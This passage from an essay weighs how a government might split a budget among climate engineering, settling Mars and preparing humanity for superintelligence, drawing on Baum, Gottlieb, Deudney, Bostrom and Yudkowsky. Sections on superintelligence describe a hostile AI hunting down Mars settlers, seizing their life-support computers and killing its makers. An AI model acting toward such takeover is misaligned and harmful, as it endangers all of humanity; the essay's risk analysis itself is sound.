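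If countries keep emitting carbon dioxide, the programme has to use more particles each year to hold the temperature steady, and stopping becomes more dangerous. Later generations would inherit this problem without having agreed to it. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so they would have to keep the aircraft flying until somebody removed the gas, or wind the programme down slowly enough for people to adapt. The government would reduce the background risk from heat but create a new one from interruption.

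Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra examined the worst version of this problem in their 2013 paper *Double Catastrophe*. They imagined a pandemic or nuclear war so severe that nobody could keep the climate-engineering aircraft flying. Survivors already struggling to find food and shelter would then face very rapid warming. The researchers thought human extinction was a plausible worst case. They argued that the decision to use climate engineering should depend on whether this double catastrophe is more or less likely than a global catastrophe from climate change alone. They also saw it as a further reason to cut emissions and to build communities that could support themselves after a collapse.

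Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied to such fears in 2018, arguing that spare equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries would protect the programme from nearly everything, including terrorist attacks and natural disasters. That is convincing for ordinary interruptions, because any country with aircraft could restart before much of the warming returned. But they made an exception for the most extreme catastrophes, the kind Baum and his colleagues had in mind. A government that expects a dangerous few decades therefore has good reason to keep any cooling programme small.

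### Research, companies and rules in 2026

Baez wanted scientists to test climate engineering before anyone needed it. He told GiveWell that researchers could release some sulphur dioxide and see how it spread. If they did too few of these experiments, people might later have to use the technology in a hurry, and it might not be safe. He had also told Yudkowsky that if cautious people avoided the subject, they might leave it to people who underestimated the risks.

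Both worries look justified in 2026. Most research is still computer modelling, but small outdoor experiments are becoming more common, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. Experiments that the public can see have met strong opposition, while similar work has advanced in less visible places. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) describes two experiments that ended after such opposition. Harvard professors planned to release chalk particles from a high-altitude balloon, but gave up in 2024 after Indigenous groups and environmentalists had organised against a test flight over Sweden. That year, the city council of Alameda, California, halted a cloud experiment that it had first heard about from *The New York Times*.

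Stardust, an American-Israeli company, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particle and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It has released its guiding principles and proposed safety requirements, and SRM360, a website that covers the field, asked outside experts about them in *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*. Stardust also appears to have carried out some outdoor experiments, but SRM360 lists their dates and locations as undisclosed. Cynthia Scharf, a climate specialist at the Center for Future Generations, told DW that private money was coming in with no accountability to anyone and could far exceed what governments had spent.

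The government could pay for public research into sulphur-based particles with little effect on its budget for AI safety. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* puts the cost of reviewing existing knowledge at $30 million to $75 million, small outdoor experiments at $70 million to $150 million, and larger tests of how the particles spread around the globe at $270 million to $1.14 billion. Even the highest estimates add up to less than half of one per cent of the government's $300 billion budget. The two projects would compete for money only if the government paid to cool the planet on a large scale, or for the much more expensive work of cutting emissions.

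Disagreement about whether anyone should do the research is a bigger obstacle than money. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on climate intervention, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found the field still deeply divided over funding, rules and whether to use the technology. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a Non-Use Agreement calling for an end to public funding. Researchers featured in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) similarly argue that international law weighs against using the technology.

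No binding global rules govern reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. Lazard notes that countries have proposed two resolutions on it at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. The closest thing to a worldwide rule is a 2010 moratorium under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States never ratified. The website Live in the Future points out that the moratorium has no means of enforcement. Many American state legislatures have considered bans or restrictions since 2024. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) features a researcher who found that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature, which makes Bostrom's concern that individuals might alter the climate on their own a little less pressing.

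### Whether climate change is an existential risk

John Halstead's 2022 report *Climate Change and Longtermism* gives one of the lowest estimates of the risk from climate change. Halstead tried to model ways in which warming could directly kill everyone and struggled to get the probability above 1 in 100,000. For indirect routes, such as a war between great powers that warming had made more likely, he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. He reasoned partly that expected emissions had fallen and that the Earth had been much hotter in the distant past without becoming uninhabitable. Ord had earlier put the risk from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for unaligned AI.

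Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame*, also from 2022, that scientists had studied the worst cases too little to be confident about them. They gave no estimate of their own, but pointed out that climate change had played a part in past mass extinctions and in the fall of earlier societies. It could also start conflicts, spread disease, and cause food and water supplies to fail in many places at once. Even if none of these killed everyone, a weakened civilisation might not recover from a nuclear war that it could otherwise have survived.

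Halstead and Kemp differ mostly over the risk climate change poses indirectly, such as through war. Suppose that all wars this century together carry a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. If climate change is responsible for a twentieth of that risk, it adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe through war alone; if a thousandth, it adds 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure that share, so both results are defensible, and Halstead's figures are less certain than they look.

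Recent forecasts support Halstead. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text put before delegates at the UN climate conference COP31 in November 2026, gives expected warming of around 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their plans. Some projections made before the 2015 Paris Agreement exceeded 4 °C. But countries may not carry out their plans, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference failed to agree on its proposed pact.

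Even a 1 in 1,000 risk is serious by ordinary standards, since few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. But it is well below the 1 per cent at which Yudkowsky said he would drop AI. If the government cares only about existential risk, and Yudkowsky or Ord is roughly right about AI, climate change does not come first.

Baez's case does not depend on any of these estimates. The World Health Organization has projected that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, through malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. That is about five million people, and it leaves out the species that concerned Baez. Harm on this scale is grave and urgent whether or not it could end civilisation. People who defend climate work by calling climate change an existential risk may weaken their case, because they invite a comparison with AI on the measure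 where climate change is most likely to rank lower.

### Waiting for AI to fix the climate

Many environmentalists fear that a promised technology will give politicians an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, a worry they first raised about climate engineering. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, said people have typically seen climate engineering as a way to deter emissions cuts (O'Callaghan, *'It's extremely controversial'*, 2026). At COP31, an alliance of campaigners condemned climate engineering and carbon capture as "dangerous distractions" (Global Justice Ecology Project, *COP31 Slammed for Putting Risky and Dangerous Technologies Over Real Climate Action*, 2026).

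The promise that AI will fix the climate could encourage more delay than the promise of cooling the planet with stratospheric particles. A politician can rely on a future superintelligence without doing anything yet, whereas relying on particles at least means paying for aircraft and answering questions about rainfall.

Technologists reply that the world is missing its climate goals anyway. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the Reykjavik summit, made a similar point about climate engineering, telling Heatmap News that the existing approach had already missed every reasonable threshold for a safe climate. COP31 lends them some support, because neither AI nor stratospheric particles caused its failure. The draft decision did not mention fossil fuels,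 and the conference closed without adopting it after objections from the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others, according to the University of Amsterdam.

Slow progress in cutting emissions is a poor reason to do less. Each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air reduces the warming people have to live through, even if the world misses its target. It also leaves less carbon dioxide for a future AI to remove.

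A government could still reasonably postpone some climate spending, such as building expensive carbon dioxide removal machines, because better AI might soon redesign them. Postponing emission cuts is riskier, because the government will need those cuts if AI arrives late or cannot settle the political disputes over who pays. Some of the money spent on cuts will have been unnecessary if an aligned AI arrives early and removes carbon dioxide cheaply, but the cuts will have spared people some heat and drought in the meantime.

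## The case for settling or remaking another planet first

People who want to settle another planet first expect that a disaster will eventually happen on Earth, and they want a second population elsewhere to survive it. Work on climate change and AI alignment is meant to prevent such disasters.

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of settling or remaking another planet. When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it wrote that reliance on one planet "constitutes a single point of failure" (quoted in City AM, *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing* that the board has granted Musk a billion shares on the condition that SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and at least a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars.

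Musk calls Mars life insurance, but he says in Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk* that a settlement would not provide it if the settlers would die when supply ships stopped coming. Firstpost quotes him as saying that a nuclear war, a meteor, or a decline in technology on Earth might stop the ships. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) also argues that a colony that depends on Earth would not insure humanity against a catastrophe here. For example, a town on Mars that imported its medicines would survive such a catastrophe only until the medicines ran out.

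### The arithmetic of a second world

Suppose that over the next century the Earth has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills everyone on it, and that a self-sufficient Mars has the same chance. If the disasters are independent, the chance that both populations die is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If any such disaster would always kill both populations, the chance is still 10 per cent, and the settlement has not reduced the risk of extinction.

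The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Let *s* be the chance of a disaster that destroys both worlds, and *u* the chance that each world, having escaped that, is destroyed by a disaster of its own. The chance of losing both is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*². If about half of each world's 10 per cent risk comes from shared causes, *s* is about 5 per cent, and *u* and the total are each about 5.3 per cent. Settling a third or fourth planet would barely help, because the total cannot fall below *s*.

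People on a second planet could also repopulate the first. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an astronomy paper, describes a self-sufficient colony as a lifeboat that could do this for the Earth. If a planet has a 10 per cent risk of losing its whole population each century, a species on one planet has a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The chance rises to 90 per cent with two planets if their risks are independent and a lost planet is always resettled before the next century begins.

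Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, gave the idea qualified support in Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary*. He was responding to *The Economist*, which had called Musk's fear of extinction "claptrap" because diseases and wars do not kill everybody. Sandberg put the natural risk of extinction at no more than about one in a million per year. But he thought human-made dangers were far more likely, and pointed out that new ones arise much faster than new natural ones. He reasoned that if each world faced the Earth's current yearly risk, a second one would at least halve the total risk.

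That is true only if shared causes make up less than half of the danger. Sandberg accepted that some dangers, such as a malevolent AI, would be unlikely to spare Mars, and replied that protection against the rest would still be valuable. That protection would be valuable, but shared causes may make up the larger part of the danger. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, and the risk from unaligned AI alone at 1 in 10. If AI would destroy both worlds, even a perfect settlement would leave about three-fifths of Ord's total in place.

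The settlement might also fail. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb assumes a 30 per cent chance of success, which he considers conservative. At those odds, attempting a settlement lowers the expected risk in the example with independent disasters from 10 per cent to 7.3 per cent, rather than to 1 per cent.

Gottlieb thinks that would be enough to justify trying. He was replying to the philosopher Ian Stoner, who argued in 2017 that people should not colonise Mars because they would damage an object of great scientific interest. Gottlieb asks readers to imagine a newly discovered pyramid that contains the best hope of a cure for cancer. Archaeologists would have to destroy the pyramid to get at it, with only a 30 per cent chance of success. He expects most people to say the archaeologists should go ahead, and saving humanity matters more than curing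 cancer.

The comparison is a fairly good reply to Stoner, but it does little to show that Mars should come first. Gottlieb stipulates that the pyramid holds the *best* hope of a cure, but a government with $300 billion still has to find out whether Mars is the best hope of survival. Gottlieb acknowledges that a full defence would have to compare the costs and benefits of settling Mars with those of other measures, such as reducing nuclear stockpiles.

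### Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war

A settlement on Mars would offer nearly complete protection against an asteroid, since one that hits the Earth will not hit Mars as well. But the danger is already small, and astronomers can reduce it for much less money by finding dangerous asteroids early. Stoner also doubts that an impact would kill everyone. He wrote that the dinosaurs died out "because they lacked blankets", not because they lacked a space programme. Gottlieb answers that the alternative to a space programme is a huge series of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years. He probably overstates how long the provisions would have to last, because the dust and soot from an impact would darken the sky for years or perhaps decades.

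Settlers would also be well protected against a pandemic. The voyage takes six to nine months, according to DW, so most infections would become apparent before the ship landed. Sandberg calls spacecraft natural quarantines for this reason. The settlers would still be at risk from a disease that stayed hidden for longer than the voyage, or from one that somebody sent deliberately.

Nuclear war is harder to judge. Stoner argues that settlers would carry the threat of war with them. Gottlieb replies that a war on Earth need not spread to Mars, and he is right as long as the settlers stay out of it. Existing missiles cannot reach them, and they would be a low priority for anyone fighting on Earth. But a country that wanted to kill them would need few warheads, because they would live in a few pressurised buildings with no breathable air outside. A settlement is therefore much safer from a war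 that escalates than from a deliberate attempt to kill every human being.

In all three cases, the settlement offers protection only if it passes Musk's test. Until it can supply itself, a war that destroys the factories and launch sites on Earth will also kill the settlers, though more slowly. Until then, nearly every disaster on Earth counts as a shared one in the formula.

### Superintelligence

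A hostile superintelligence, unlike an asteroid or a virus, might look for survivors on Mars, since they could build a rival AI. It could also reach them easily. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get to Mars, and the settlers would depend on software for their air and water. If the AI could not take over their computers remotely, it could send a spacecraft, probably a better one than people know how to build. Even an AI with no interest in the settlers might eventually try to use the planet's materials.

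This is why many people who study AI risk think a Mars settlement would give almost no protection against a superintelligence. It might help with lesser AI disasters. For example, if military AI systems started a nuclear war by mistake, the settlement would give the same protection as it would in any other nuclear war.

Musk heard the objection in 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told him that AI would defeat his plan for Mars, according to Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk got warning AI could destroy Mars colony* (2023). The investor Peter Thiel said that by 2024 Musk had come to believe AI "would follow you to Mars" (UnHerd, 2025). However, Thiel was talking mainly about escaping American politics, and said the government would follow too.

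SpaceX's plan makes Earth and Mars less independent of each other. In early 2026 Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into SpaceX. As Roytburg explains, robots would build the habitats, grow the food and make the fuel, and the AI that runs them would have to be on Mars because signals from Earth take too long. If the same company supplies AI to both planets, one hidden fault could endanger both.

The plan may also bring superintelligence closer. SpaceX's AI division spent $7.7 billion on capital equipment, mostly chips, in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX expects a Moon base to serve as a stepping stone to Mars and to allow an enormous increase in computing power for AI. By Yudkowsky's 2008 reasoning, that increase would be a net harm. An investor who buys SpaceX shares to pay for a refuge is also funding more AI, and possibly a danger the refuge would not protect against.

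A minority view is that a well-established Mars settlement might improve the odds that the first superintelligence would be aligned. The participant who proposed this in an online debate agreed that nobody on Mars could hide from a superintelligence. But if the journey cost half a million dollars and the settlers designed their institutions from scratch, Mars might attract unusually capable people who would cooperate on safety better than teams on Earth. They might even build the first self-improving AI. Others doubted that AI researchers would want to go, or suggested that moving to another country would bring many of the same benefits. The proposer expected AI to arrive too soon for the idea to work, and did not recommend spending money on it.

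Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, also sees some benefit in settling separate worlds. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he writes that if AI destroyed one outpost, people elsewhere might survive and learn from the failure. He adds that people could test advanced AI on an isolated outpost without risking everyone. But he expects superintelligence to arrive well before any lasting settlement.

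Garrett suspects that the same thing happens to every technological civilisation, and that this is why astronomers have never detected another one. He estimates that our galaxy has about one civilisation sending out radio signals for every 100 years that a typical one lasts. If AI ends them after 100 to 200 years, there would be only one or two at any time, including ours.

This is weak evidence about AI. The factor of one-hundredth rests on optimistic guesses about how often life and intelligence arise. Some biologists' guesses are many orders of magnitude lower, in which case the galaxy would be quiet even if civilisations lasted for millions of years. An AI that killed its makers could also spread across the galaxy, and Garrett agrees that machines would be well suited to space travel. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly objects that a civilisation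 with advanced AI and automated industry should at least be able to send out quiet probes. Garrett's comparison of how fast AI and space technology develop doesn't depend on this astronomy, and it leads him to make regulating AI his main recommendation.

### Refuges on Earth

A refuge could also be underground or in Antarctica. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) is a joint answer by Nick D and Rob S, who began on opposite sides of the question. They concluded that refuges on Earth would protect people about as well as refuges in space in most disasters, and should come first because they would be much cheaper and safer to build.

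Their estimate for Mars starts from Musk's figure of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a city of a million people. Scaled down to 4,000 families, or about 16,000 people, that is $1.6 billion to $160 billion. For Earth, they used the world's largest office building, which would cost about $1 billion today and has room for the same number of families. The cost per family is therefore $250,000 on Earth and between $400,000 and $40 million on Mars.

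Both figures are too low, because the one for Mars covers only transport and the one for the Earth leaves out the equipment for producing food and energy. The scaling also favours Mars, because Musk wants a million people so that the city can make everything it needs. Gottlieb cites an estimate that about 5,000 people could sustain a population over the long term, but 5,000 people could not run all the industries that supply a modern hospital. The difference in cost is still very large. If a refuge on Earth cost five times the estimate, a dozen would take a fifth of the government's $300 billion budget. At the top of Musk's range, transport to Mars alone would cost more than thirty times the whole budget.

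Nobody has built a refuge of this kind. The closest attempt was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of about three acres in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Over 16 months, bacteria in the rich soil used up so much oxygen that its share of the air fell from 20.9 to 14.5 per cent. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic until staff outside pumped in more oxygen. On Mars, the same mistake could have killed them. Since a Martian city would need the same technology, it makes sense to get it working on Earth first.

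Another advantage of a refuge on Earth is that Earth would probably still be the better place to live after almost any disaster. People leaving a bunker after a pandemic would find air, water, soil and abandoned machinery. After the worst asteroid strike or nuclear war, they might have to stay sealed in for much longer, and Nick D and Rob S accept that their refuge would then need to be nearly as self-reliant as one on Mars.

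Supporters of settling Mars have two good replies. Gottlieb points out that researchers have questioned how much refuges on Earth would help, and argues that a colony as far away as Mars could protect against more dangers, such as global pandemics. Nick D and Rob S add that a refuge on Earth is easy to close. A parliament that lost interest could send everyone home in a week, whereas bringing thousands of settlers back from Mars would cost billions. But settlers who still depended on supplies from Earth could die if their government lost interest in the colony.

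People may also be willing to pay for Mars but not for a bunker. Sandberg suggests that money for space comes partly from a different "account", because people want space travel for science, profit and freedom as well as safety. This is a good reason not to complain that Musk should have spent his fortune on bunkers, since he might never have done so. It doesn't apply to the government, because its three projects draw on the same account.

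### What terraforming would add

A pump failure can kill settlers in sealed habitats. If they could breathe the air outside, they could survive many more accidents, spread across the whole planet and live with much simpler technology. *Space Development and Space Science Together* treats breathable air as essential to a real second home, because Mars would otherwise remain too inhospitable to support a large population without help.

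Terraforming would add no protection against extinction in the next few decades, since estimates of how long it would take range from 1,000 to 100,000 years. A breathable atmosphere also would not stop a superintelligence. And terraforming would do far more damage than a few sealed towns to the untouched planet Stoner wants to preserve.

Sandberg gives a different reason to remake Mars: a second living world might be valuable in itself. He assumes that Europeans spend about €11.5 billion a year on nature for its own sake, and that this buys one more year of a healthy environment. The Earth's biosphere may last up to another billion years. If terraforming Mars added as many years of a healthy environment, it would be worth roughly €10 billion billion, or more than a hundred thousand times the world economy.

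The calculation treats a year of life on Mars in the distant future as equal to a year of life on Earth now. Many people who would pay to protect an existing rainforest would not pay the same to create one on a dead planet. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't justify hurrying, because a delay of a century would lose very little out of a billion years. Sandberg himself suggests that learning to think about such long-term choices may deserve priority over settling Mars.

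### Whether expansion into space adds to the danger

Some projects offer enormous benefits but could destroy civilisation if they fail. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, compares them to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse to play, but someone poor and seriously ill might accept. Baum's two main examples are climate engineering and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is capable across many fields.

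Suppose such an AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same whether or not anyone launches it. Baum asks whether a 51 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify launching it, and leaves the question open. He also points out that the answer depends on what would happen without the AI. If humanity would otherwise have a 60 per cent chance of dying out, a 50 per cent risk might look attractive. He therefore suggests that improving people's lives could reduce the danger from AI, because people would be less tempted to gamble on it.

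Baum lists space colonisation among the technologies that do not pose this dilemma, because he sees large benefits and relatively little risk. A working refuge on Mars could also make some other gambles less catastrophic, because people there would survive if climate engineering stopped suddenly and civilisation on Earth collapsed. They probably would not survive a hostile superintelligence, so a government would be making a terrible mistake if it took more risks with AI because it had a Mars settlement. Baum still opposes investing in space colonies for protection now, because refuges on Earth are more cost-effective.

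The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space is itself an existential risk. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that people should give it up for at least the next several centuries. Settlers who can move asteroids to mine them can also aim them at the Earth. Colonies might fight each other or the Earth, and even a peaceful world government might become a tyranny to defend itself against rivals on other planets. Bowen explains in a review of the book that life in space could also encourage dictatorship, because habitats will need strict control over their inhabitants.

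*Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* reports that Deudney also thinks colonies would make AI more dangerous, because governments on Earth could not stop a distant colony from building an unfriendly AI. Garrett's isolated test site would then be a place where nobody could enforce the rules. Deudney has the better argument if a superintelligence could get from Mars to Earth as easily as from Earth to Mars.

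His point about asteroids is also strong. Crawford (2022) defends space settlement in a review of *Dark Skies*, but agrees that without some government over the colonies, a deliberate asteroid strike in the next few centuries would almost certainly be more likely than a natural impact that destroys civilisation. Bostrom's rate for asteroids at least a kilometre across implies about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a natural impact per century. Even a small chance of somebody using an asteroid as a weapon could exceed that.

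The arithmetic for a second world assumed that settling Mars would not change the danger to the Earth, which Deudney disputes. In the example with independent disasters, settlement cuts the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. To cancel that benefit, it would have to add about a 9 per cent chance of a war that destroys *both* worlds. That is a lot, so settlement could still reduce the risk of extinction even if Deudney is partly right. But a war that destroyed only the Earth would kill billions of people, and it would still count as a success in this calculation if Mars survived.

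Critics doubt that Deudney's alternative would turn out better. *Dark Skies* (2023), a review by a self-described adversary, finds little support in Deudney's book for that prediction. Somebody would also have to keep people from leaving the Earth for centuries, and a government strong enough to do that might become the tyranny Deudney fears. Crawford would rather bring the colonies into a federal world government from the start. He compares Mars to Hawaii, which belongs to the United States though it lies in the middle of the Pacific. That is possible, but no such government exists yet, and a settlement built before then would face the dangers Deudney describes.

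Deudney supports spending on some space projects: scientific missions, satellites that check whether countries are keeping arms-control and environmental agreements, and, if necessary, defences against asteroids. The government could pay for all of these without sending anyone to live on Mars.

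## The case for making humanity ready first

A Mars settlement or a cooler climate would be useful whether it was achieved before or after superintelligence arrived. Projects meant to make that arrival go better lose most of their value if they finish late. Alignment research is the obvious example, but some people would put other preparations ahead of it because they believe that alignment is too hard for today's researchers, or that today's governments would handle even an aligned superintelligence badly. Some would start by making people more capable, some by developing a safer technology that could come before AI, and some by improving institutions.

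### Training more careful thinkers

Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent alignment researcher, was deciding what to do with his life when he read Yudkowsky's advice to Baez. In *Timescales Matter* (2011), he agreed that the date of AI's arrival need not settle the choice between environmental work and AI. But he thought the date mattered a great deal for his own choice between research on friendly AI and increasing the number of altruistic people who reason well.

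Christiano accepted that somebody should work out how to make AI friendly before anyone could build it, but he was not convinced that one more person should begin immediately. Training other people might eventually lead to more alignment research, because some of them would go on to do it.

Suppose a researcher can either start on alignment today or first spend five years training three people who would not otherwise work on it. If AI arrives in 20 years, starting today gives 20 years of research, while training first gives 15 years from each of four people, or 60 in total. If AI arrives in six years, training first gives only one year from each person, or four in total, while starting today gives six.

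The example assumes that four people get four times as much done as one. Christiano saw that this might be false. If progress depends on one person thinking about the whole problem for a long time, three extra colleagues may not make up for a five-year delay.

One commenter compared the situation to a strategy game such as *Civilization*, in which players build up their economy first and later switch to racing for the finish, and thought Yudkowsky's median date of 2030 was annoyingly close to the time to switch. Another worried that a movement devoted to training might produce only people who cheered for friendly AI, and wanted some of them to do research to prove that the training worked. Christiano replied that this would prove nothing to outsiders, who could not judge the research. His reply was reasonable in 2011, before researchers had powerful systems to experiment on.

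Christiano was rather sceptical in 2011 that AI capable across many fields would arrive within a couple of decades. AI has advanced so much since then that, by his own reasoning, direct work is now the better choice, at least for people who can already do it.

### A ban while enhanced people grow up

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ordinary people can solve alignment, however well trained they are. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the problem looks solvable in principle, but that when people today believe they have solved it, their belief is poor evidence that they have, as it was for alchemists who thought they had learned to turn lead into gold. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not survive a similar mistake about superintelligence.

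Advocates of making humanity ready first also reject asking AI to solve alignment. An AI that could do so would have to be clever enough to be dangerous, and people would have no reliable way to check its answer. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a mathematical proof, but nobody knows how to state the whole of alignment as a theorem.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose stopping the development of advanced AI and then using biotechnology to make some people a step or two more capable than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that even more capable people would notice when they were rationalising, and would eventually expect a plan to work only when it would.

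Supporters of enhancing humans first expect enhanced people to be much easier to trust than AI, because their brains and emotions would be like everyone else's. They accept that a group in charge of building superintelligence might try to seize power. To reduce that danger, they would choose people who are already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly, and put them in a well-designed institution.

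The ban has to come first because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies. People who dislike enhancement can still support the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and want governments to explore other options. Bostrom points out that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration even though they seem to want superintelligence eventually. Somebody would therefore have to decide when the researchers had succeeded, and a country that distrusted the researchers might never agree that they had.

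The most developed method of enhancement is reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of future children. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) defends it but accepts that it would be almost useless if AI capable of taking over the world arrived within 15 years. The children would first have to grow up, and a commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* thinks it would be 20 to 25 years before they were working researchers.

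No known method of enhancing adults is likely to produce a large effect, although this approach sounds faster. Researchers would have to try one treatment after another on adult brains, and each experiment might take months or years. By contrast, billions of living people already provide evidence about which genetic variants are associated with higher intelligence.

The length of the ban is therefore critical. Suppose the first enhanced researchers start work 25 years after it begins. If the ban has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 78 per cent chance of lasting until then. If the yearly chance of failure is 5 per cent, the chance of lasting that long falls to 28 per cent. The researchers would still have to solve the problem. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* could barely see a route to any ban, let alone one that would stop reckless developers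 for ten or twenty years.

*Isn't AGI coming too soon* answers its title question without relying on a ban. Assume that dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and that enhancement would make the world safe in 50 years. If extra funding shortens that to 40 years, the risk falls by about 5 percentage points, which is the chance that AI would first arrive in the ten years saved. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, the risk still falls by about 1 point.

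The arithmetic is right, but it depends on enhancement making the world safe and on money saving a whole decade. If the chance of both is only one in ten, the 5 points become half a point. That might still be good value. According to the same post, the field is so small that a newcomer might be the third person trying to speed it up, compared with the 3,000th person in AI safety.

### Whether smarter people would build AI sooner

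The blogger tsvibt argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would help safety more than it would help dangerous research. Building a safe superintelligence takes more ideas than building a dangerous one, just as helping a patient through surgery takes more knowledge than cutting them open. AI developers can also learn from failed attempts, as long as none of them kills everyone. The people responsible for safety have to be right the first time, so they must rely on theory and foresight, where extra intelligence should help most.

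Enhancement might also weaken the motive for building AI. If millions of exceptionally clever people were already curing cancer, companies could no longer claim that only AI could do it. Cleverer AI researchers might also recognise the danger sooner. Yudkowsky's history is mixed evidence for that, since he came to see the danger, but only some years after his 1999 plan.

In the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt sets out the opposite case. Very intelligent people may be drawn to AI because it is technical, ambitious and well paid. They would help regulation less, since it depends mainly on persuading politicians and negotiating laws, which require time and patience more than brilliant ideas. AI companies might also hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them.

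The sequel distinguishes between large training runs and theoretical work on new kinds of AI. Large training runs need huge data centres, which inspectors can find, while a theorist may need only an ordinary computer. A ban would therefore work better against the training runs. But enhanced people would probably speed up the theoretical work more than the training runs, which could shorten the ban that was supposed to give them time.

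Yudkowsky and Soares's plan could avoid some of this danger if only a small, carefully chosen team were enhanced. But tsvibt thinks restricting access is unfair and largely impractical, and assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone. Parents would want the same technology to protect their children from disease, so a government could hardly reserve it for alignment researchers.

In one argument, tsvibt asks whether making everyone *less* intelligent would reduce existential risk. If it wouldn't, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be optimal, then raising it should help. This argument is less convincing for AI than for most dangers, because less intelligent people would probably take longer to invent superintelligence. Enhancement looks much safer if a ban can also stop theoretical research, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

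### Emulating human brains before AI

Whole brain emulation means scanning a person's brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer, so that the model thinks as that person does. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether it would be safer to have this technology before AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his discussion, gives three possible advantages: people understand how human minds behave, emulations would start with human values, and progress might be slow enough for people to keep control.

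Bostrom doubted all the supposed advantages of developing brain emulation before AI. Nobody knows how an emulation would behave after somebody modified it. A crude scan might copy a person's skills but lose some of their values, and human values are not always admirable. A slower transition would give people more time to respond, but it might also leave many competing groups in charge instead of one.

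A failed attempt at brain emulation could be worse still. Engineers might learn enough about the brain to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. It could be as hard to understand as a brain but lack a person's compassion. Even after a successful attempt, somebody would probably go on to build an AI more powerful than any emulation, so humanity would face two one-off risks instead of one.

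Suppose that going straight to superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that introducing emulations first carries a 5 per cent risk, and that emulated researchers then reduce the risk of the later step to 10 per cent. The chance of surviving both steps is 95 per cent of 90 per cent, so the total risk is 14.5 per cent and introducing emulations first is safer. If the researchers reduce the later risk only to 16 per cent, the total risk is 20.2 per cent, slightly higher than that of going straight to superintelligence.

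If there is also a one in three chance that the project produces neuromorphic AI instead, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk rises to about 23 per cent, even with the more helpful emulated researchers. That is worse than going straight to superintelligence. Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but he was unsure about the total risk once he added the second.

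The physicist Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks creating brain emulations before superintelligence could still be safer than building superintelligence directly. People could choose intelligent and ethical volunteers to scan, test the emulations psychologically, and have them work on AI safety. If such a team could not make superintelligence safe, ordinary researchers would be even less likely to succeed. Eth also cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might think about 1,000 times faster than people. But in the economy Hanson describes, employers choose emulations for profitability, and competition could lead companies to neglect safety.

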